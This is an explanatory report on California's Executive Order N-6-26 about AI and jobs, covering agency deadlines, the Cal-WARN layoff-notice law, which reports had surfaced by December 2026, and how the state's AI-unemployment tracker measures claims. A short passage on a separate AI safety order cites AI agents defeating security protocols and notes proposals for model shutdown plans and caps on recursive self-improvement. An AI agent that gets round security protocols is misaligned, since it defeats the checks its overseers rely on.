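# California agencies' recommendations on AI and jobs under Executive Order N-6-26

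## What the order required, from whom and by when

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Executive Order N-6-26 on May 21, 2026. He told state agencies to study how artificial intelligence is affecting jobs in the state and to send him proposals for warning and supporting people who lose work because of it. The day before, Meta, the owner of Facebook, had laid off 8,000 workers, with its chief executive citing AI in a memo to staff, CalMatters reported. State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* has fourteen numbered paragraphs, only some of which include dates. The main proposals were due on November 17, 2026, but no copy had appeared publicly by December 6.

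### What a governor's order can do

California's constitution gives the governor "the supreme executive power" and the duty to see that officials carry out the law, according to Ballotpedia's *Article V, California Constitution*. The governor therefore supervises the heads of state agencies and can instruct them through executive orders. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992), quoting a 1980 opinion, describes such an order as a formal written directive that guides subordinate officers in enforcing the law. Asking for reports is one of the least contentious uses of this power. A separate section of the constitution lets the governor require agencies "to furnish information relating to their duties," according to Justia's *California Constitution Article V*.

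According to the California Attorney General, a governor may not use an executive order "to amend the effect of, or to qualify the operation of existing legislation." A statute sets how much notice employers must give before a layoff, so Newsom could not lengthen that period by order and could only ask for advice on how to change it. Governors have more power in a declared emergency, but Newsom declared none over AI and jobs. In a 2021 case about pandemic orders, summarized by Justia, a state appeals court accepted that the Emergency Services Act allows law-making orders.

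The order gave private employers no new duties, as the law firm Duane Morris told its clients a week after the signing in *California State Agencies Ordered to Study the Impact of AI in Employment* (2026). Another firm, Akin, went further in *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts*, writing that the order "does not have the force of law." That is right for employers but a little too sweeping for the agencies, whose heads answer to the governor. Nobody else can hold the agencies to the order, because under its last clause it "does not, create any rights or benefits" enforceable in court against the state, its agencies or anyone else. A laid-off worker or a union therefore cannot sue under the order if a report comes late or never comes.

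### The agencies

Most of the work fell to the Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA, or the labor agency). Its secretary sits in the governor's cabinet and oversees seven departments, boards and panels, with a combined budget of $14.7 billion and about 11,700 employees, according to the State of California's *Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA)*. One of those departments, the Employment Development Department (EDD), runs unemployment insurance and job training programs, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *About LWDA*. EDD also receives employers' layoff notices.

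Several bodies outside the labor agency also have roles. The Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, known as GO-Biz, promotes business growth and includes an advocate for small firms. The Department of Finance prepares the state budget. The Government Operations Agency handles state administration, such as purchasing and technology. The Jobs First Council coordinates a program through which the state paid regions to write their own economic plans. Local workforce development boards oversee job-search help and training in their areas and send teams to meet workers before a large layoff.

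### Tasks and due dates

Newsom set some deadlines as a number of days and one as a calendar date, October 15. The 90th day after May 21 is August 19, and the 180th is November 17. Duane Morris arrived at the same dates.

| Due | Task | Responsible body | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19, 2026 | Review of academic research on AI and the California labor market, including early warning signals | Labor agency, GO-Biz and Department of Finance | 1 |
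| August 19, 2026 | Dashboard of AI's effects on employment, built on unemployment insurance data | EDD | 7 |
| October 15, 2026 | Review of how collective bargaining is dealing with AI and other new technology | Labor agency | 4 |
| October 15, 2026 | Review of existing workforce training programs | Labor agency | 5 |
| October 15, 2026 | Options for steering AI development toward the public good | Government Operations Agency | 9 |
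| November 17, 2026 | Recommendations on the state's layoff-notice law | Labor agency | 2 |
| November 17, 2026 | Review of the safety net for displaced workers, including severance and stock | Labor agency | 3(a) |
| November 17, 2026 | Workplan to raise awareness of and enrollment in employment insurance programs such as Work Sharing | Labor agency | 3(b) |
| November 17, 2026 | Action on volunteer and service opportunities for the long-term unemployed | Labor agency with the governor's service office | 3(c) |
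| November 17, 2026 | Recommendations on connecting unemployed workers to training | Labor agency with the Jobs First Council | 3(d) |
| Twice a year through 2027 | Summary of what businesses report about technology's role in hiring and workforce decisions | EDD | 6 |

Paragraph 5 requires a review of training programs by October 15. It also tells EDD to write an "AI playbook" with the local boards for helping workers in occupations exposed to AI, but sets no deadline for it. The paragraphs on high-unemployment regions, employee-owned companies, AI adoption by small businesses and a single website for state services also set no deadlines. Universities and colleges received a request rather than a command. Paragraph 14 requires agencies to incorporate into all work under the order, "to the extent practicable," the findings of Engaged California, an online forum where the state was gathering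 residents' views on AI.

Little time remained in 2026 to act on the items due in November. The Legislature had to pass its bills by August 31, as Virginia Young of the employers' association CEA noted in a July post, *Will California's WARN Act Catch Up With AI?* (2026). Newsom, who is in his second and final term, leaves office on January 4, 2027, seven weeks after the deadline. A change in the statute based on the labor agency's advice would need approval from the next Legislature and the next governor.

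### What the November items had to contain

Paragraph 2 required the labor agency to recommend revisions to the layoff-notice law so that it is "responsive to, and effectively provides early warning data on, emerging industry trends." The paragraph does not mention AI. Newsom left the agency free to propose ways to get better data from existing notices, new triggers for notice, or both.

Paragraph 3(a), the broadest of the five, calls for a review of policies that give displaced workers a safety net, "including severance and other forms of compensation such as stock," and of publicly subsidized temporary jobs. Where practicable, the agency also had to compare practices in other countries. The review is compulsory, but the paragraph calls only for "any recommendations for incorporating such policies or strengthening existing programs," so a review that made no recommendations would still meet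 the terms.

Under 3(b), the agency had to produce "a workplan for expanding awareness of and enrollment in employment insurance programs." The order's example is Work Sharing, in which an employer cuts hours instead of jobs and EDD pays the workers partial unemployment benefits. Newsom's preamble describes such programs as "currently underutilized," so the task is to get more employers to use existing programs.

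Paragraph 3(c) told the labor agency to "identify, promote and enhance service opportunities" for people out of work for a long time, for example through California Volunteers, the state's volunteering office, and to explore ways to expand the California Service Corps. Paragraph 3(d) called for recommendations on "improving efforts to connect unemployed workers to opportunities for training," including through the Workforce Pell Grant, a federal grant for short job-training courses. These four items and the layoff-notice recommendations make up the 180-day submissions, although 3(c), unlike the paragraphs around it, does not require the agency to produce a document or send the governor anything.

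### Who was to receive the work

Under paragraphs 1, 2, 3(a), 3(b), 3(d) and 9, the documents go "to the Governor." Paragraphs 4 and 5 name no recipient. No paragraph requires an agency to publish its review or recommendations, and the closing call for "widespread publicity and notice" applies to the order itself, not the reports. Only the dashboard and the business feedback, which EDD must put into its California Labor Market Review, take a form that suggests public release. The law firm Dechert's *Governor Newsom's AI Executive Order* (2026) describes reports as "due to be published by August 19," but the order contains no such requirement.

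The state's open-meeting law probably doesn't give the public access either. The California Attorney General concluded in 1992 that the law covers commissions a governor creates by executive order, but not an agency head who consults advisers. Newsom gave these tasks to existing agencies rather than creating a commission. So if nothing is posted online after November 17, the governor may have received a finished report, or there may be no report.

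The order's numbered paragraphs do not require agencies to draft regulations. Future regulations appear only in the preamble, as something that study might help to guide. Some early accounts described the assignment wrongly. In the Miami Herald's *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers*, a Sacramento Bee story from the day of the signing, Lia Russell wrote that agencies would have to "research and draft regulations." The difference matters to employers because regulations, unlike recommendations, can bind a company. Russell also wrote that the labor agency would do its share in the six months after the 90-day research review. Both periods began on May 21, so the later deadline was in November, not the following February.

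Russell also listed universal basic capital, or plans that let citizens invest in companies through public wealth funds. The California Governor's Office press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), mentions the idea, but the signed order does not name it. The closest provisions are paragraph 10, on employee ownership, and paragraph 9, whose options may include programs that direct part of AI companies' revenue to beneficial uses of AI.

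Law firms made smaller errors. Dechert wrongly listed the layoff-notice review among the October 15 items. Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* described paragraph 6 as "biannual employer reporting," but EDD does the reporting, using information from businesses.

### Cal-WARN as it stood in May 2026

Paragraph 2 concerns the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or Cal-WARN, which makes larger employers give 60 days' written notice before a mass layoff, a closure or a relocation. Section 1400.5 of the Labor Code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, defines a "covered establishment" as an industrial or commercial facility, or part of one, that has employed 75 or more people at some point in the past 12 months. The count is by facility, not by company. This is easy to miss in the checklist that opens the California Employment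 Development Department (EDD)'s *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*, where the wording is "you employ 75 or more employees." Part-time staff count, but EDD leaves out people with less than six months' employment in the past year.

Three events at such a facility trigger the duty:

- a layoff of 50 or more employees within any 30-day period;
- the end, or near end, of operations there;
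- a move of all or nearly all operations to a place 100 miles or more away.

For a closure or a move, no minimum number of jobs applies. A "layoff" is a separation "for lack of funds or lack of work," whatever the cause of the lack. (Moving a call center abroad has its own rule, and its own penalties.)

Under section 1401, as FindLaw gives it, the notice goes to the affected employees, EDD, the area's workforce board and the top elected official of every city and county where the jobs are. A physical calamity or an act of war excuses the employer from giving notice. The law doesn't cover seasonal staff or crews hired for a single project in film, broadcasting, construction or similar work. EDD describes another exception, for an employer that was seeking capital or business and would have lost the chance of getting it by giving notice. This exception requires a finding by the state's Department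 of Industrial Relations and applies to closures and relocations, but not to mass layoffs.

An employer who fails to give the required notice owes each worker back pay and the value of lost benefits, including medical costs that the company's health plan would have covered. Under section 1402, as published by FindLaw, this liability runs for the length of the violation, up to 60 days or half the number of days the person worked for the employer, whichever is less. Because the statute's definition of "employee" requires six months' employment, 60 days will nearly always be the lower limit. An employer who gave 20 days' notice would owe for the 40 days it fell short. Wages that the employer pays during the violation reduce the amount it owes.

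There is also a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, according to EDD's chart. Under section 1403, which FindLaw reproduces, the penalty applies when an employer fails to notify the public bodies, unless it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. EDD collects the notices but does not enforce the law. The state Labor Commissioner can investigate, and workers can sue.

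Employers in California must also comply with the federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*. Like the state law, it requires 60 days' notice, with similar back pay and the same $500 figure, but it covers fewer layoffs.

| | Cal-WARN, May 2026 | Federal WARN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A facility with 75 or more people, part-timers included | A business with 100 or more employees, leaving out part-timers, or 100 or more who together work at least 4,000 hours a week |
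| Mass layoff | 50 or more people in 30 days | 50 or more in 30 days if they are at least 33 percent of the site's staff, or 500 or more; part-timers do not count |
| Closure | Any number of jobs | 50 or more jobs, leaving out part-timers |
| Relocation | A move of 100 miles or more | No separate trigger |
| Temporary layoff | Can require notice even if it lasts a few weeks | Requires notice only if it lasts more than six months |
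| Several small rounds | Only a 30-day window counts | Rounds within 90 days add up, unless the employer shows separate causes |
| Sudden business reverses | No exception | Employer may give shorter notice |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner, and lawsuits in any competent court | Lawsuits in federal district court |

If a site with 300 full-time employees lays off 60 of them in a month, Cal-WARN requires notice but federal law does not, because the layoff affects only 20 percent of the staff. The entry on temporary layoffs comes from a dispute at the shipbuilder NASSCO, which told about 90 employees not to return for four to five weeks. Both sides agreed that federal law did not apply, according to Justia's *Internat. Brotherhood of Boilermakers etc. v. NASSCO etc* (2017). The appeals court still held that state law required notice, though it tied its ruling to "the particular circumstances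 of this case," according to the opinion on the Caselaw Access Project.

Federal law is stricter than Cal-WARN on small rounds of layoffs. Suppose a company with 200 full-time employees at one site cuts 30 in early January, 30 in early February and 30 in mid-March. Cal-WARN never applies, because no 30-day window contains 50 layoffs. Federal law adds the rounds together, for a total of 90 people, or 45 percent of the staff, and requires notice unless the company can show that the cuts had separate causes. Workers would have to bring the case themselves, since the U.S. Department of Labor has no role in seeking damages, according to its *Plant Closings and Layoffs*. A company that moves work to software one team at a time could well cut staff in this pattern.

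The required contents of a notice had changed shortly before Newsom signed the order. *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026), from the California Employment Development Department, explains that since January 1, 2026, a law known as SB 617 has required employers to state whether they will arrange help for the workers through the local board, through someone else or not at all. Employers must also describe CalFresh, the state's food aid program, and give a working email address and telephone number. The notice must still include the details required by federal law, such as the job titles affected, the number of people in each and the date of the first departures. In May 2026 an employer did not have to give a reason, so a company that had replaced its claims department with software could file the same notice as one that had lost a contract.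 A company that had only stopped hiring filed no notice. On September 30, seven weeks before the labor agency's recommendations were due, Newsom signed SB 951, which adds disclosures about AI and automation to the notice.

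## Checking what the agencies delivered

Searches up to December 6 found public work from only one of the ten tasks with a single due date. That work, EDD's dashboard, went online on June 25, almost eight weeks early.

The agencies may have met their deadlines for the nine reports that were not found. A report is late only if, by the due date, the agency had not finished it or had not sent it to the governor where the order required that. The governor may have received a report on time and kept it private, which the order allows. No known statement from his office or an agency establishes whether any of the nine was late, so they can only be described as "not found."

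The "not found" results are more reliable for the research review, the layoff-notice recommendations and EDD's AI playbook, because those were searched for by name. The results for the other items come from more general searches about the order. Search engines can also take months to index a state document, so they could easily miss one posted in late November. The publication pages of the labor agency, EDD and the Government Operations Agency are the places to check first.

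| Due | Item | Public record at December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 | Research review | Not found |
| August 19 | Dashboard | Public since June 25, with monthly updates |
| October 15 | Collective bargaining review | Not found, general searches only |
| October 15 | Training review | Not found, general searches only |
| October 15 | Options for steering AI toward the public good | Not found, general searches only |
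| No date | EDD's AI playbook | Not found; EDD has funded a related strategy |
| November 17 | Layoff-notice recommendations | Not found |
| November 17 | Safety-net review | Not found, general searches only |
| November 17 | Workplan for Work Sharing and similar programs | Not found, general searches only |
| November 17 | Service opportunities | Not found, general searches only; the order requires no document |
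| November 17 | Recommendations on links to training | Not found, general searches only |

### The dashboard and the research review

Newsom announced the dashboard, called the California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT), 35 days after he signed the order. It sorts unemployment insurance claims by the AI exposure of the lost job, a score for how much AI could do, or is already doing, the tasks of that occupation. Researchers at the California Policy Lab, a University of California group, developed it with the California Employment Development Department (EDD). *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the tracker as released under the order. The lab's own page, *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), has the same date as the governor's announcement. EDD's later *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S.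 Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* puts the launch in July. Both dates are before the August 19 deadline.

Five weeks is very little time to match claims records to exposure scores, write a report and a technical appendix, and build a public website, so the lab and EDD had probably started before Newsom signed the order. If they had, the early delivery is weak evidence of how quickly the agencies could do tasks they started from scratch on May 21.

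Paragraph 7 called for a dashboard "showing AI's impacts on employment across various sectors." Users can break down unemployment claims by industry, region, age, education, gender, and race and ethnicity, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026). They can also download the figures. Monthly updates continued well past the launch, and by mid-October Hyman and colleagues had posted data for September. EDD therefore produced the kind of dashboard Newsom asked for, but it is harder to judge whether it shows AI's impacts, because a claim records a job loss without establishing that AI caused it.

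The research review was the other item due in August. On the day of the signing, the Governor of California (2026) promised "a new report" with best practices and early warning signals, drafted in consultation with labor, industry and academic experts. If the agencies had not finished it by December 6, it was 109 days late on that date.

The report that the lab published alongside the tracker in June is an original analysis of one state dataset, not the missing review. Paragraph 1 required a survey of the academic research as a whole, including, where practicable, the best ways to spot a coming labor disruption. Those methods would have been useful to the labor agency in its work on layoff notices. The June report does cover one of the review's required topics, the effects on particular demographic groups. It found no large disproportionate rise in claims from AI-exposed jobs by race, ethnicity,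 gender or age.

### Engaged California

The agencies also had to draw on the findings of Engaged California, the state's online forum. The state ran two pilots, one of them after the Los Angeles fires, then opened the forum to all residents on May 7, two weeks before the order. In the order's preamble, Newsom describes the new round as "focused on the economic and labor impacts of AI."

Anyone could sign up, answer questions about AI in their work and its effect on the economy, and suggest actions for the government to take. A smaller group, chosen to reflect the California workforce, would then discuss those ideas in live forums, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). The questionnaire closed on July 2 and small-group discussions followed, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Engaged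 California's *Participation* includes a glossary for participants that covers automation, reskilling and the monitoring of workers.

Government Technology reported that state staff used a large language model to ask questions about the comments, such as which themes were emerging, and to help sort and summarize them for the final report. Jeffery Marino, who directs the state's Office of Data and Innovation, told the outlet that the results depend on how well the state publicizes the chance to comment.

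Newsom announced the report on October 13. Engaged California's *What we heard* gives a combined total of more than 2,700 participants for the surveys and the live discussions. That is a respectable number for a consultation, but it can't be read as a poll. Anyone could sign up for the first phase, and people who volunteer to answer questions about AI are likely to have stronger views on it than those who don't. The live groups were supposed to correct for this, but without separate figures, a reader can't tell how much of the result comes from them.

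Three themes drew the most support, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news item based on the governor's announcement:

- holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause;
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources;
- setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely.

None of the three headline findings is about jobs. The comments chosen as illustrations concerned data centers, bias testing before a model's release, and making companies "open up their black box." The consultation began with questions about work, but Engaged California now describes the subject more broadly as how AI should be "built, used, and governed." Accountability for harm could be stretched to cover lost jobs, but the announcement did not make that link. Readers have to look for what participants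 said about layoffs, retraining or pay in the full report, which the state has linked from the same page.

The timing also limited how the agencies could use the findings. They came out 55 days after the research review was due and two days before the items due October 15. Only the November submissions, due five weeks later, could have drawn on the published report, though agencies may have seen the comments earlier. The announcement names the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Data and Innovation as the state bodies developing the program, but not the labor agency, which had to submit most of the proposals. It also names outside partners such as Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

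### The October 15 items

For the collective bargaining review, the labor agency had to consult unions, employer groups and experts about how AI is being handled in contract negotiations, including how workers get a voice when an employer adopts it. The aim was to find lessons from unionized workplaces that could apply to others. No published version has been found, and because paragraph 4 names no recipient, the agency could have completed the review without sending it to anyone.

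The training review had a more specific test, which was whether existing programs are "fit for purpose and targeted towards growing industries and professions." Newsom's office has published many figures on training, including more than 674,000 places in programs that combine paid work with learning, supported since he took office in 2019. These totals show how much training the state has backed, but not whether trainees found work in growing fields or whether any program should be cut or redesigned. A review would have to answer both questions. The labor agency also started a pilot called AI-Ready California, which awards short credentials in AI literacy, but this is a new program and doesn't assess the existing ones.

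The California Employment Development Department (EDD) had to write the AI playbook and advise the local boards on using federal job-training money for AI literacy courses. The closest public thing to the playbook is a grant of nearly $750,000 to the California Workforce Association to develop a statewide AI workforce strategy for the 45 local boards. EDD announced the award in *California Invests in the Future by Preparing Workers and Employers*.

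The strategy could serve as the playbook, since it has the same audience and much the same purpose. But funding the strategy doesn't mean it has been published. The order also assigned the playbook to EDD, and nothing yet shows that EDD regards the association's work as fulfilling that assignment. The playbook has no deadline, so it would be hard to call late.

For the fourth item, the Government Operations Agency, not the labor agency, had to give Newsom options for changing AI developers' incentives so that more of them work on problems the market neglects. Paragraph 9 lists three examples: partnerships between government and business, computing power reserved for research in the public interest, and "voluntary or mandatory programs" that direct part of AI companies' revenue to beneficial uses. A mandatory revenue program could be the most expensive idea in the order for AI companies, but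 Newsom only asked the agency to consider it. No public document shows whether the agency recommended or rejected it.

### The November 17 submissions

Employers have the most reason to look for the layoff-notice recommendations. Newsom signed SB 951 before they were due, so the law is not a substitute for them. The agency may have endorsed the new law, asked for more or proposed something different, but there is no public evidence for any of these.

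The three worker-support documents that the labor agency had to send to Newsom have not appeared publicly either. The safety-net review should be the easiest to recognize because it covers severance and stock. The training recommendations should carry the names of both the Jobs First Council and the labor agency.

The task on service opportunities may never produce a report. Evidence of delivery might instead be a new recruitment drive, more places in the California Service Corps or a program for long-term unemployed people. An outsider would have to compare those programs before and after May 2026 to see whether the order changed anything.

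On December 6, the deadline was only 19 days past. A governor's staff can spend that long reading a set of proposals and deciding which to back, so the silence is weak evidence that the agency was late. It is somewhat stronger evidence of lateness for the items due in August and October, though the governor could have received those on time and held them back.

### The November safety report

On November 18, one day after the deadline, Newsom's office released a major AI report on a different subject. The report contains recommendations from the Government Operations Agency and has the file name "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond." Anyone searching for a California AI report from November 2026 will probably find it first.

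According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency proposed that:

- the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- companies report more safety incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, with power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency;
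- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these proposals deals with layoffs, severance or retraining. The announcement mentions workers in a list of policy areas where California already has laws. The full text may mention jobs in passing, but it was written for a different order, so it would still not be one of the missing submissions. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom told agencies on September 18 to develop safety rules for AI, two years after he vetoed tougher ones. The preamble of that order, Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), mentions people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products and AI agents defeating security protocols.

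The safety report is probably not the Government Operations Agency's overdue response to paragraph 9, although it comes from the same agency. Paragraph 9 is about funding and encouraging useful AI, while the safety report proposes ways to restrain dangerous AI. For the safety report, the agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Paragraph 9 required it to consult University of California academics, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and the private sector.

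Newsom's office published the safety report's recommendations two months after he asked for them, with a press release and a link to the full document. It had also publicized the Engaged California report, as well as the tracker on the day it launched. Given this record, the lack of any announcement about the jobs proposals suggests that they were unfinished or that Newsom was not ready to make them public, but it doesn't show which.

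### Requesting an unpublished document

To find out what the agencies delivered, anyone can request copies of their documents under the California Public Records Act without giving a reason. The agency has 10 calendar days to decide whether it has records that it must disclose, and can take up to 14 more in unusual circumstances, such as a need to consult another agency. These limits apply only to the decision. The agency just has to estimate when it will provide the copies, and requesters often wait much longer for them.

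The labor agency would therefore have to answer a request it received on Monday, December 7, by December 17, or by December 31 with the full extension. Newsom leaves office on January 4. A departing governor's records go to the State Archives, and he can restrict access to some of them. The labor agency keeps its own files, which is one reason to send the request there instead of to the governor's office.

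Two exemptions could let the agency withhold documents. The first covers "correspondence of and to the Governor." Six of the order's provisions call for documents addressed to him, including the layoff-notice recommendations, and the agency might argue that these are correspondence. The second protects officials' decision-making process. In *Times Mirror Co. v. Superior Court* (1991), the Los Angeles Times had asked for five years of Governor George Deukmejian's appointment calendars. The California Supreme Court held that the calendars were not correspondence but still let Deukmejian withhold them. It reasoned that they would reveal too much about how he made decisions, and that this clearly outweighed the public's interest in seeing them.

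That ruling helps a requester on the first exemption, because a 40-page review is not obviously a letter. It hurts on the second, because policy advice to a governor who has not yet acted on it is more central to decision-making than a list of meetings. The requester's best reply is that an agency must release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A summary of published research or a comparison of severance laws in other countries is mostly fact, so the agency could black out its recommendations and release the rest.

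The bargaining review, the training review and the playbook are better documents to request. The order does not direct the agencies to send any of them to the governor, so the correspondence exemption should be harder to invoke. The playbook is also guidance for local boards, which makes it difficult to withhold as private advice.

A good request would quote the paragraph of the order that requires the report, ask for the final document, and ask separately for any record of when the agency sent it and of any extension. If the agency withholds a specific report under an exemption, the report almost certainly exists, and its date would show whether it was on time. If the agency replies after the deadline that it has no such record, the report is probably late, or the agency never wrote it. A requester who thinks a refusal is wrong can't appeal within the agency and has to sue in superior court,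 but an agency that loses must pay the requester's legal costs.

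## Reading the evidence on AI and job losses

By early December 2026, no public data showed a statewide wave of AI layoffs in California. But unemployment claims had risen among some groups of workers in jobs exposed to AI, and national payroll records suggested that employers were hiring fewer young people for such jobs. The tracker provides the most detailed evidence on California, though its monthly figures are easy to misread.

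### From a claim to a monthly figure

The tracker counts initial claims for unemployment insurance. The program pays up to $450 a week for up to 26 weeks to people who lost a job through no fault of their own and had earned enough beforehand. According to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*, a claim becomes part of the monthly figures in this way:

1. A worker files a claim and picks the occupation of the lost job from a standard list. Nobody verifies the choice, and the tracker leaves out claims with no occupation.
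2. The researchers give the claim the AI exposure score of that occupation.
3. They sort it into a high, moderate or low exposure group. "High" means the top quarter of scores.
4. They add up each group's claims for the month. The total includes claims that people reopen after a spell back at work, so one person can count more than once.
5. They average each month with the two before it, which smooths out sudden jumps. For some figures they also make a seasonal adjustment, which removes the rise and fall that claims follow every year.

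The second step is imprecise because the state records occupations under broad codes from an older federal system, and one code can cover a dozen or more modern occupations. The researchers give each code the average score of its occupations, weighted by how many Californians held those jobs in 2021. The technical appendix to *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code that covers bookkeepers, who score 0.80, and stock clerks, who score 0.18. The code's average is 0.53, just above the 0.49 cut-off for high exposure, so a stock clerk who files a claim under it counts as highly exposed to AI.

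### Potential and observed exposure

The tracker uses two scores. Potential exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a large language model could speed up. A team of OpenAI and academic researchers published the method in 2024, after rating 19,265 tasks. A task scores 1 if a model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with more weight given to important tasks. The score does not indicate what an employer will do with the time saved, such as cutting staff or getting more work from the same staff.

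Observed exposure reflects how often people use Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, for an occupation's tasks. The researchers take each task's share of Claude conversations, divide it among the occupations that share the task, and add up the results for each occupation. The cut-off for high exposure is 0.107, but this measure uses a different scale from the potential measure.

Occupations with similar potential scores can have very different shares of observed use. Proofreaders have a potential score of 97.5 percent and account for 0.04 percent of observed use, while computer programmers have a potential score of 95 percent and account for 6.16 percent. Across all occupations, the correlation between the two measures is a moderate 0.55. One reason it is not higher is that software developers are overrepresented among Claude's users.

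The measures therefore label different people as highly exposed and give different totals. For 2023 through 2025, 30.3 percent of claims were high-exposure on the potential measure and 38 percent on the observed one. Each cut-off takes in the top quarter of scores. The observed figure is higher because the occupations above its cut-off happen to produce more claims, not because AI use has overtaken AI's potential. It makes sense to follow one measure over time, but not to compare the two measures' levels.

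Both scores are also old by AI standards. The observed measure comes from conversations in December 2024 and January 2025. Hyman and colleagues reran their main analysis with a March 2026 update that includes business use of Claude and still found no break in the trend for any exposure group.

### The June 2026 study

In their first analysis, Hyman and colleagues compared claims from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their monthly charts run from January 2019 to May 2026 but omit March 2020 through January 2022, because the surge in pandemic claims would have obscured other changes. To see whether the mix of claimants had changed, they compared 2017–2019 with 2023–2025.

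The researchers found no statewide surge in claims. Claims from the three exposure groups moved roughly in parallel before the pandemic and after ChatGPT's release. On the potential measure, high-exposure jobs accounted for 27.8 percent of claims in the earlier period and 30.3 percent in the later one, an increase they did not find statistically significant.

Some groups did see a clear rise in high-exposure claims:

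- **College graduates:** Monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree went from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still at about 16,000 in May 2026.
- **The Bay Area:** Claims rose by more than 50 percent and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. The region in this comparison is San Francisco and three counties to its south, without Oakland.
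- **Technology-heavy industries:** Claims jumped in 2023 in both the information sector and professional services, which includes many software developers.

The California Policy Lab's press release *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) adds that unemployment claims in the information sector later returned to their earlier level, while claims in professional services stayed up. It also attributes the graduates' figures to people with master's degrees and doctorates, but the study reports them for people with bachelor's degrees.

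The timing is a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the rise. Graduates' claims peaked only eight months after ChatGPT came out, then fell. Business use of AI grew from under 10 percent of companies in 2022 to more than 50 percent by February 2026, according to figures the study cites. If AI had been the main cause, claims should have kept climbing as more companies adopted it. Technology companies were also undoing their pandemic hiring in 2023, and interest rates were high. In the Bay Area, the average exposure score of claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release.

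These other causes do less to explain why claims in several of these groups were still above their 2019 levels in 2026. Hyman and colleagues think AI's effects may be "starting to surface," which is plausible, but their method can't confirm it. They compared monthly totals for pairs of groups, which shows how far the totals moved apart but doesn't provide a margin of error or an estimate of AI's effect.

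They also tested whether AI layoffs would show up in claims records. They chose six large employers that made mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025 and publicly attributed them to AI. Workers at those companies filed about 100 claims a week before the layoffs. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially in high-exposure jobs. About 58 percent of the affected workers claimed benefits within 10 weeks.

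The test worked for large, sudden layoffs when the researchers already knew the employer and the date. Users of the public tracker can't look up an employer, and a company that cuts a few jobs at a time wouldn't cause a visible spike.

### The monthly figures since June

Hyman and colleagues had scheduled the latest figures, which cover October, for release on November 12, five days before the labor agency's main deadline. High-exposure claims were about 49,800 a month on the potential measure, down 1.3 percent from September, and about 64,500 on the observed measure, down 2 percent. The researchers have described every monthly change since June as within the normal range. They plan to release the November figures on December 17.

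| Three-month average to | Potential measure | Observed measure | Seasonally adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 52,300 | 70,300 | No |
| July 2026 | 52,800 | 72,500 | No |
| August 2026 | 52,200 | 71,800 | No |
| September 2026 | 49,900 | 65,300 | No |
| September 2026 | 50,500 | 65,800 | Yes |
| October 2026 | 49,800 | 64,500 | Yes |

September appears twice because the researchers gave an unadjusted average in their September update, as a footnote explains, and an adjusted one in October. Subtracting October's 49,800 from August's 52,200 mixes the two, and part of the apparent fall could be the usual autumn pattern.

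The September update is also confusing because it reported that high-exposure claims had risen modestly from August and that the three-month average had fallen from about 52,200 to 49,900. Both can be true because the first statement is about a single month after seasonal adjustment and the second is about an unadjusted three-month average.

The August average covers June, July and August, and the September average covers July, August and September. Because September replaced June, a fall of 2,300 in the average means that September had about 6,900 fewer claims than June. The fall does not show whether September had more or fewer claims than August.

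Suppose the unadjusted counts were 55,000 in June, 52,000 in July, 49,600 in August and 48,100 in September. These numbers are invented, but they produce the two published averages. Claims fell by 1,500 from August to September. If they usually fall by 2,500 between those months, the seasonally adjusted count would rise by 1,000 because the drop was smaller than usual. A reporter could therefore present the same update as good or bad news, but neither account would tell readers much about AI.

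### What claims data miss

People can only file an unemployment claim if they have lost a job, so nobody files when a company leaves a vacancy unfilled. A graduate who has never been hired has no earnings record and can't claim. Independent contractors and other self-employed people are not eligible either, and some workers can't claim because of their immigration status. Others don't claim because they find work quickly, stop looking or don't know about the program. Even in the six large AI layoffs, about four in ten workers had not claimed within 10 weeks.

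The tracker's charts also omit people aged 16 to 25, because so few of them file claims that the figures fluctuate widely. Other research finds the largest effect among these workers, whose data are in the downloadable spreadsheet.

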